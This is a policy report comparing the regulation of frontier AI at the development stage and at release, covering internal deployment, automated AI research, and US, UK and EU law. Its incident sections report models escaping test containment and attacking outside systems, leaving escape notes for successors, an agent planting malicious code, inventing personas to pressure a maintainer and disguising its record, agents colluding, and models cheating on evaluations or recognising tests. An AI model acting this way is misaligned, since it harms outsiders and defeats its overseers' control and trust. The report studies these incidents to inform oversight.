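# Regulating AI autonomy and self-improvement: oversight during development compared with oversight at deployment

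## Where in a model's life the risks of autonomy and self-improvement arise

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the newest in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. Laws usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them. The company that trains a model, called its developer, sells access to it and also uses it internally, and a growing share of that internal use is building the next model. Governments can regulate deployment, which starts when the model is released to customers or the public, or development, which covers the research, training, testing and internal use before release. Regulating at release is more familiar, but a model that can act for hours without supervision, or help design its successor, can do damage before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

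### From first experiment to release

Work on a new model begins with small experiments. Researchers change the network's design, its data or the way it learns, test the change on a small model, and keep what looks likely to work at a larger scale. Hardly anyone outside the research teams sees these small models, which have access to almost no other systems. But the previous frontier model already writes code and monitors experiments for the same researchers, so it contributes to the new model from the start.

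The developer then pretrains a large network on enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting it on thousands of chips over weeks or months until it predicts well what comes next. Engineers can look at error curves and at samples from saved copies. The network takes no actions at this point. Pretraining produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and the main worry is that someone will steal it.

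In post-training, the developer turns this raw predictor into an assistant or an agent. This includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scored highly. A model that practises programming needs a computer, which the developer supplies inside a container, an isolated computing environment. The model therefore starts to act during training, when perhaps only the training team can see what it does, and what it can access depends on how well the container isolates it.

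Testing overlaps with all of this. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, check the model for dangerous abilities. They often reduce its safeguards first, because a model's refusal to do a task doesn't show whether it could have done it.

Once the developer judges the model useful enough to work with, it opens the model to some or all of its staff. This stage is internal use, which much of the literature calls "internal deployment". The model may read and change the company's code and start experiments on its chips. The stage can be long. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the few known cases: OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release, and it finished its Voice Engine in late 2022 but opened it to the public only in early 2024.

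After release, anyone with an account can use the model, not only employees. Customers connect it to their own files and systems, and outsiders can now examine it, but the released model has no access to the developer's training code. The developer continues to retrain it or add tools for as long as it is on sale, usually while a successor is already in internal use, so a large company has models at several of these points at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the steps into three stages with different protections: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

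### Autonomy, automated research and the closed loop

Model autonomy means a model's ability to carry out long tasks and make choices without human direction. The usual measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. It is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR could only estimate sixteen hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, because it did not have enough long tasks to measure further.

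One use of that ability is automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and reserves "fully automated" for the case where AI systems run the entire process. The two are far apart. The research group Epoch AI divides frontier research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. When OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into these categories, it found that use had grown in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

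Recursive self-improvement happens if people have little or no remaining part in AI development, and each model builds a better one that does the same. Anthropic defines it as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not reached that point. Exactly where recursive self-improvement begins is open to dispute once a statute has to define it. The distinction between partial and full automation can also mislead. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February, objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that development could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. A company where people still choose every project could be developing AI several times faster than its safety procedures assume.

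### How internal use differs from release

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect such a system to differ from its public version in its safeguards, its permissions and the work it does.

A public model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, and its developer may have switched off abilities such as internet access. Inside the company, researchers also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including dangerous ones. Developers have a commercial incentive to put stronger safeguards on public models, because a public failure loses them customers and damages their reputation, while safeguards often make a model less useful to staff. Models used internally also have broader permissions, which the primer sorts into access (reading code, data and security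 documentation), writing (producing the code that will train later models) and execution (committing that code, or launching jobs, without waiting for a person). In the extreme case, a model could alter its own training or oversight mechanisms, or those of its successor, which no customer could give it permission to do.

Who has access to the model also matters. Access may extend to the whole company, including contractors, or only to a few teams or the leadership. Restricting access limits careless use but leaves fewer people able to object. The user is increasingly another AI system. The model's work ranges from answering an employee's questions to replacing whole teams.

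In 2025 most of this was inference, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence of what internal systems could access. Companies have since published some. Anthropic describes an engineer giving Claude access to a computing cluster during a live failure that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude examined the running jobs and found the faulty setting in about two hours. Claude also reviews proposed changes to the company's code before they are merged. At least at Anthropic, then, internal systems do have wide permissions. The evidence is more mixed on the prediction that internal safeguards would be weaker. In August 2026 OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted the model to higher-security research environments well before release. Internal controls can therefore be stricter than the primer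 feared, but this depends on the company choosing to make them so.

### Harm that needs no release

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and colleagues found some empirical support for the letter's claim that full automation is close, but they judged that the claim that it would be dangerous rests more on qualitative argument. That is fair overall, but the evidence is much better for some dangers than for others.

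Loss of control is the best-supported risk. The theory starts from misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. A misaligned system is "scheming" if it hides this gap and works around its overseers. Stix and colleagues imagine a model whose mission is to improve AI research. It delivers savings, and its developers give it more resources and freedom. Ethics reviews and human arguments then slow it down. Each time it quietly gets round one of these obstacles, training reinforces the habit, until the model is protecting its mission from the people who set it. Because it also helps to build later models, it could pass the problem on to them.

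When the primer appeared, the supporting evidence was clumsy scheming in laboratory tests. In July 2026, an incident went beyond the laboratory when OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test of their cyber abilities with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a page of a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed it. Fist and colleagues note that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also reported incidents during cyber testing. They also cite a press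 report that one OpenAI model left notes telling future models how to escape containment, though the location and contents of the notes remain unclear.

These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before release and that containment fails in practice. There is no known case of the later steps in the scenario, in which a model corrupts its successor or entrenches itself in a company's systems.

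A second danger is speed, which can cause harm even if the models do not misbehave. If capabilities arrive faster than companies and governments can prepare for them, there may be no defence in place when one turns out to be dangerous. In a rough calculation, Stix and colleagues suppose that algorithms currently improve so that each year the same performance takes a third of the computation, and that an internal model raises that yearly factor from 3 to 9. The time *t* needed for one year's worth of today's progress then solves 9^*t* = 3, which gives half a year. Their primer describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but it is only a doubling. At triple the rate, algorithms would improve by a factor of 27 a year, and a year's worth of today's progress would take four months. Both results illustrate an assumption and are not measurements.

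The effects of a faster pace depend on the field. Fist and colleagues note that in cybersecurity, defenders with early access to a model can find and patch weaknesses before attackers get it. No such patch exists for an engineered virus, and lost preparation time can't be recovered. There are modest signs that checking already lags behind production inside AI companies. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and OpenAI writes that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace. It is harder to tell whether progress as a whole has sped up.

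The evidence is weakest for concentration of power. The concern is that a company might keep its best models for itself, use them to pull further ahead, and end up with abilities in persuasion, intelligence analysis or cyber operations that rival a state's. Stix and colleagues add that outsiders might not notice, since gains from better software need no conspicuous new data centres, and that a handful of executives with private access could even attempt a coup without the many accomplices coups have needed in the past. Fist and colleagues call such risks speculative and cite as precedents the Dutch East India Company's seizure of the nutmeg trade and the United Fruit Company's part in the Guatemalan coup of the 1950s. These show what powerful companies have done, but not what a lead in AI would allow. The primer also expected developers to release less as competition sharpened, but so far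 the wish to sell has been strong. OpenAI began to roll out Astra around the start of September 2026 even though, as Kahn reports, it was the first model the company had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code without accounting for their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

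The experiments are better evidence of which parts of research have passed from people to AI. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In another test, teams of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen both the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

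It is less clear how good models' research judgement is. Anthropic selected 129 moments because a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models to suggest a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the human's choice in 64% of cases, according to another Claude model acting as judge. On a comparison set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

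OpenAI uses a different measure. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, and the median researcher spent more than $600 a day on agents. The company says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. Humans still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. According to newer figures from November, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and did well at checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

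None of these numbers measures how fast AI itself is improving. Agent-workdays and dollars are inputs, and METR found that Anthropic's earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Code is an output, but it is hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who stresses that colleagues disagree with him, has modelled what the eightfold figure might imply for research. In a simple version of the problem, coding once took a share *c* of a researcher's time, and every result needs code and other work in fixed proportion. Even if coding came to take no time, output could grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *c*). If coding once took half the day, both results and code could at most double. An eightfold rise would require coding to have filled at least seven eighths of the day. It seems more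 likely that much of the new code is for work that staff would once have skipped, which Anthropic says does happen, or that people now use code in place of other effort.

Measurements of the models themselves do not settle whether AI research is accelerating itself. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously, while Fist and colleagues, citing METR's January 2026 estimates, still give seven. They also contrast Anthropic's benchmarking, which shows a steeper trend starting with the Mythos models, with Epoch AI's, which showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Epoch AI does find an earlier speedup in April 2024, when the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90% faster. That was before coding agents were in wide use, and it roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models,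 which work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first reasoning model came out in September 2024, the best score has risen at a constant 14 points a year, whereas the rate ought to increase if AI research were accelerating itself.

The sharpest scepticism comes from the writer Ramez Naam, whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have published about real work inside the companies. Extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that the best models of September 2026 should manage tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% success. OpenAI's internal figure is about twelve minutes and Google's is about nine, so the forecast is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. These figures conflict less than they first appear to with the 46% success rate on multi-hour tasks, because a model that succeeds at half of its long tasks can still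 be reliable only on short ones. Naam's comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less, though Naam acknowledges that METR had already found AI to be accelerating progress there. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest survey of public models, adds that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. On balance, the evidence indicates that the automation of research tasks is heavy and growing, and that it has sped up work at some companies, but it does not show a runaway loop.

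A government need not wait for that dispute to end, but it does have to choose where to act. Release is public and comparatively easy to police, but by then a model may have spent months working on its successor. Internal use comes earlier and leaves little evidence outside the company. Training comes earlier still, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Rules on training would affect research that changes from day to day, and they can fail to achieve their aim. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, computing power for that class of model fell by 59.2% in the training work it analysed, but other models used about 85% of the computing power freed. Fist and colleagues warn that slower research could also delay medicines and other benefits. The choice of stage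 therefore depends on which ones the law can reach and how much intrusion and delay is acceptable in regulating them.

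## Rules that apply when a model is released or used

Regulation at release follows a sequence also used for medicines and aircraft. Once a model is finished, the developer or an outside body tests it. The results determine the conditions of release, such as extra safeguards or a short list of permitted customers. The model then goes on sale, users and researchers find faults, and the developer fixes or withdraws it, voluntarily or under orders.

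The US government took several of these steps, out of order, in the summer of 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at their request, began with a limited preview instead of an open launch. The technology news site TNW (2026) reported roughly 20 approved partners. In July, the administration cleared the model for a broad launch. Congress had passed no law giving the administration explicit authority to do any of this.

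### Testing by government institutes

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards for these tests. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

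Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that AISI already receives the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He defended the voluntary arrangement but did not rule out legislation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* assesses autonomy by scoring models on basic precursor skills, simplified AI research tasks and simplified self-replication tasks, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers. These tests give early warning of an ability but do not show what a model would do with it inside a company that builds AI.

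Neither institute's agreements let it stop a release. OpenAI has proposed making CAISI's evaluation compulsory, and Khan (2026) analyzed that proposal in detail in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Under the proposal, CAISI still could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Anthropic prefers a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan lacks an agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and Anthropic's plan has the same problem, since a regulator has no pass mark to apply without such a measure.

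### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive it early, chiefly to protect critical infrastructure.

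The order's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may happen before public release, though press accounts often describe the period as a review before public release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

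The order's main weakness on autonomy and self-improvement is that its threshold measures only cyber ability. A model could be excellent at AI research and stay below the threshold, although the programming skill this requires would probably also make it good at finding software flaws. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release, so it never begins if a developer keeps a model for its own use.

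The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents. Most of what is known comes from people briefed on it. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and that officials want versions as close to launch-ready as possible. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

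Critics disagree about whether the arrangement is too strong or too weak, but they agree that it is too secretive. The Center for American Progress considers it effectively a licensing system, because the action against Anthropic showed other companies what could happen if they displeased the government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank on the right, similarly complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. This would add an outside check without making the thresholds public. It seems more workable than publishing them, because a published cyber threshold might help attackers as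 well as developers.

### The case for acting at release

A finished model's weights stay the same during testing, so testers can run it a hundred times, a second laboratory can repeat the work, and a regulator can say exactly which version passed. A model in training changes from day to day. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, but they concede that these properties are also hardest to assess then.

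Outsiders can examine a released model, and they are good at finding faults its makers missed. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made threats and tried to seduce users, and that people got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch. CFG uses these cases to argue that testing before release is inadequate. They also show how quickly the public finds faults in a released product, and a regulator that can order corrections benefits from this free testing.

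A rule that applies at release also leaves developers free to do research, and most experiments never become products that it would cover. Legislators don't have to decide which research activities are dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Regulators don't need to settle this to apply a rule at release. The developer brings its model to the evaluator, so officials don't have to read research notes or learn which experiments failed. Governments also need fewer specialists, who Lorica expects will be hard for them to hire.

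Lorica, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks catastrophe unlikely, would by default apply existing law to AI products, sector by sector. TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* mentions that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others have proposed independent referees to test models before deployment. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an August article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves, while Google wants updated laws for harms such as those to children and an independent body to verify voluntary safety audits.

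Lorica is sceptical of new regulation, but he supports some oversight of development as well as release rules, because the incidents of 2026 happened during development. He would require companies to watch for unauthorised activity by their agents and to report serious incidents involving internal models. He also likes the idea of letting independent evaluators examine those models.

### Regulating the model or its uses

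Deployment-stage rules can apply to the model or to what people do with it. A rule on models requires the developer to test or limit the system before release. A rule on uses applies to users, such as a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI or a criminal who breaks into computers with it. The June order contains both kinds. Besides the model framework, it directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. Britain tends to regulate uses. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes a "context-based" approach that works through regulators.

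Ball and Ramakrishnan set out the standard arguments for regulating how AI is used and for regulating the models themselves. Rules on uses let developers experiment without having to get licences or meet technical standards. Rules on models put the burden on the few companies that build them, so everyone else can adopt AI without needing a compliance department.

One objection to use-based rules, such as the EU's AI Act and the American state bills modelled on it (including one considered in Texas in 2025), is that their total burden may be heavier. If every business that uses AI has to document and justify what it does, many will put off using it, and developers will lose those customers even though the rules fall on users. Autonomy adds another problem, because a rule on uses assumes that a person chose the use, but an agent can choose a harmful method that its user never asked for. Prosecutors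 can charge a hacker who directs an agent to attack a bank, but it is much less clear whom they should charge when the agent was told to solve a puzzle and attacked the bank on its own initiative.

Model-based rules have to define which models they cover, usually by training computation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. OpenAI's o1, released that same month, spent extra computation on reasoning before it answered. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost certain the bill would not have covered it. Counting operations is also difficult, because a regulator must decide whether to include the computation that produced synthetic training data, and whether to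 count twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's most telling example is a covered model that does automated research and discovers a much more efficient design. Its developer then trains a successor on that design with too little computation to reach the threshold. The law could cover the successor because a covered model helped design it, but then someone would have to decide how much of the discovery came from the model and how much from human researchers, and do so again for the next generation. A computation threshold therefore works worst when self-improvement is going well. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of particular models or uses.

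Regulating use is still the sensible approach for hazards that depend on the setting, such as biased loan decisions. But an agent's tendency to deceive people to get its work done can appear in every setting, and it makes little sense for each sector's regulator to discover it separately.

### What a release test can reveal about autonomy

The clearest evidence comes from a test in late July 2026, in which AISI had agents attack a simulated computer network in 122 runs across seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in ten of the runs the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to press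 the project's maintainer into accepting it, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused the code. In another group of actions, an agent left messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Only seven months earlier, the UK government had said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its announcement of AISI's first trends report, that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. So testing a finished model can expose deception, persistence beyond the limits of a task, and cooperation between agents, which all affect how far anyone should trust a model to work unsupervised.

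Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of its 43 attempts (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, out of 35 (3%). These frequencies are less informative because the runs were not independent, as some agents picked up what earlier ones had left, and because faulty instructions had convinced some agents that the puzzle had no legitimate solution. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

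The timing is also a problem for anyone relying on tests before release. Both models were already available outside their companies when AISI made the discovery, which came while it was comparing two versions of a cyber exercise rather than clearing a model for release. Similarly, AISI published its finding about OpenAI's Astra on September 28, about four weeks after the model's rollout began. It found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

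Models can distort their own test results. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, though TNW reports that no model has yet got a false result past the institute's manual review. CFG worries that a model could recognise a test and hide its dangerous abilities. This is already partly possible, because an agent that AISI placed in a sandbox in early 2026 worked out which organisation was running it. Measured ability also rises when testers allow an agent more computation. eWeek points out that a legal requirement would have to specify whether to test the model alone or an agent equipped with tools, credentials and network access. This matters because what a model can do after release depends on what people connect to it, even though its weights are fixed.

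Other harms, such as the Hugging Face break-in, happen too early for a release test to prevent. In August, Nolan reports, Meta disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems after an outside testing firm, Irregular, gave it internet access by mistake. Handing a dangerous model to an evaluator therefore doesn't remove the risk of escape, because the model could escape from the evaluator's systems. A release test also can't undo a theft of the weights or the work a model has already done on its successor, and the version ready for launch may not be the one that did that work. According to Lorica, public use may also fail to reveal the risks of giving a model access to a company's research tools and training systems.

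### How release rules influence development

Supporters can reply that companies build with the release test in mind. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Few companies would spend that much on a model they expected a regulator to block. A developer that knows evaluators will look for deception has reason to look for it first, while training can still correct it. There is some evidence of this influence. AISI says in its factsheet that developers have used its findings to strengthen their safeguards, and OpenAI changed the launch of GPT-5.6 within two weeks of the action against Anthropic.

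However, both examples concern what customers receive. The incentive is strongest for faults that a test can detect in the submitted version, and much weaker for a less restricted model that only employees use. It can even be counterproductive, because a developer that expects trouble at release can postpone it and keep using the model for its own research. The model earns no revenue there, but it may help the developer build the next one sooner.

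The unpublished American framework apparently has one provision that would restrict a company's use of its own model before release. Nolan, citing Axios, reports that the submitted model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the government's review, and that the company's employees have only limited access to it. The restriction would last at most 30 days, start only when the model is nearly ready to launch, and apply only if the company chooses to submit the model.

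## When the law reaches a model that is never released

A law whose duties begin at release never applies to a model that its developer keeps for itself. Several laws now apply earlier, at least in part. How early a law applies depends on its trigger, the event or fact that brings a legal duty into force. Lawmakers have roughly five triggers to choose from.

Release is the easiest trigger to observe. A law can instead apply when a company first uses a system for its own purposes, which EU law calls putting it into service "for own use". A trigger based on training computation can take effect before the model exists, because developers plan their training runs and know roughly how large they will be. A duty can also depend on how staff use a model, for instance whether they rely on it heavily or give it access to sensitive systems. Finally, a law can depend on the company's revenue or research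 budget, regardless of the model. Revenue is fairly easy to check, but only the company knows how much its own staff use a model, and that is the most important fact when the risk comes from automated research.

Most actual laws combine several of these, with different duties starting at different moments.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much computation, so a company can come under the law on the first day of a training run.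 A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, though lending it to an outside evaluator doesn't count. A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. But whether or not it releases anything, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it tests for and limits catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It also has to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Large developers regularly send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments,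 and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, including those involving unreleased models.

The law does not define "extensively". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a comparison of four laws and bills, treats this as the critical ambiguity in SB 53 and its New York counterpart, because the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how far they depend on its output. The problem is real but narrower than the paper suggests, because the word appears only in the provision on reviewing assessments. The provisions on managing internal risk and on sending summaries to the state apply to any amount of internal use. A more serious weakness is that the summaries cover only the assessments a company has made. A company that makes few assessments will therefore have little to send, even though its framework has to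 describe some way of assessing internal risk.

The revenue test leaves a larger gap. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing has no revenue, so it can't be a large developer unless an affiliate earns enough, however much computation it uses. A company like this might never release a model. It would have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not have to give the state a framework or an account of internal use. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, which also would not have covered a company that earns nothing. Legislators raised the threshold in response to opposition, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology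 will send the legislature recommended changes each year, starting by January 1, 2027.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they bring the act into line with California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same $500 million revenue test and definition of deployment as California's law, and it also leaves "extensively" undefined.

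Unlike California, New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, under section 1428 of the amended text published by the New York State Senate. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts but not its models, so officials will know which companies might have a powerful unreleased model but won't be able to tell from the filings whether any of them has one. Registration opened in November 2026.

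The act covers a model only if a company develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. A developer could avoid the act by keeping its training and users out of the state, although having even one New York employee work with the model might count as operating there in part. The act exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and the Empire AI consortium, but not commercial research. New York is better placed than California to settle what "extensively" means, because the act allows an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write rules to implement it.

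### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has no provision on internal use as explicit as California's. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) weighs the arguments on both sides and concludes that internal use can bring a developer under the Act, but accepts that the question is still open. Pistillo also co-wrote the Apollo Research primer on internal deployment.

Whether the Act covers an unreleased model depends largely on whether the model is part of a system, meaning a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Article 2 applies the Act to providers who place a system on the EU market or put it into service, and putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives staff in an EU office an unreleased coding agent seems to fit this description, wherever it built the agent. Article 2 also covers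 organisations in the EU that use a system under their own authority, and companies abroad whose systems produce output for use in the EU. This last provision might apply if an agent in California did the research and the company passed the results to colleagues in the EU.

However, the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk attach to general-purpose models, and Article 2 mentions these models only when a provider places them on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model can't do much research without tools and access to code, so almost every model in serious internal use would be part of a system. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than broadening "placing on the market" to include a company's use of a model in its own business,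 which would leave hardly any difference between that term and "putting into service". Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion, but they cite an earlier version of Pistillo's paper for it, so their agreement adds little independent support.

The best objection rests on a passage in the same recital that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that research on a future model is not essential to anything it sells today. The obvious reply is that the future model is the product, and that a model that does much of the work of building it is essential. This reply seems right if the company intends to sell the future model, but it is much less convincing if the company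 means to keep that model internal too.

European Commission guidelines list use for internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market, which supports the case for covering internal models. But both the argument for coverage and the main exception to it rest on Recital 97, and a recital can only help interpret the Act's articles, not override them. A court that gave the recital little weight would weaken both.

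Article 2(8) of the Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes into service or onto the market. This exclusion ends when internal use begins, so the Act can still cover internal use, but it is unclear whether the exclusion includes all of the experiments, pretraining and post-training that come first. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) similarly leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could say that this describes its unreleased model, but that depends on whether internal use has already placed the model on the market, a question that leads back to Recital 97.

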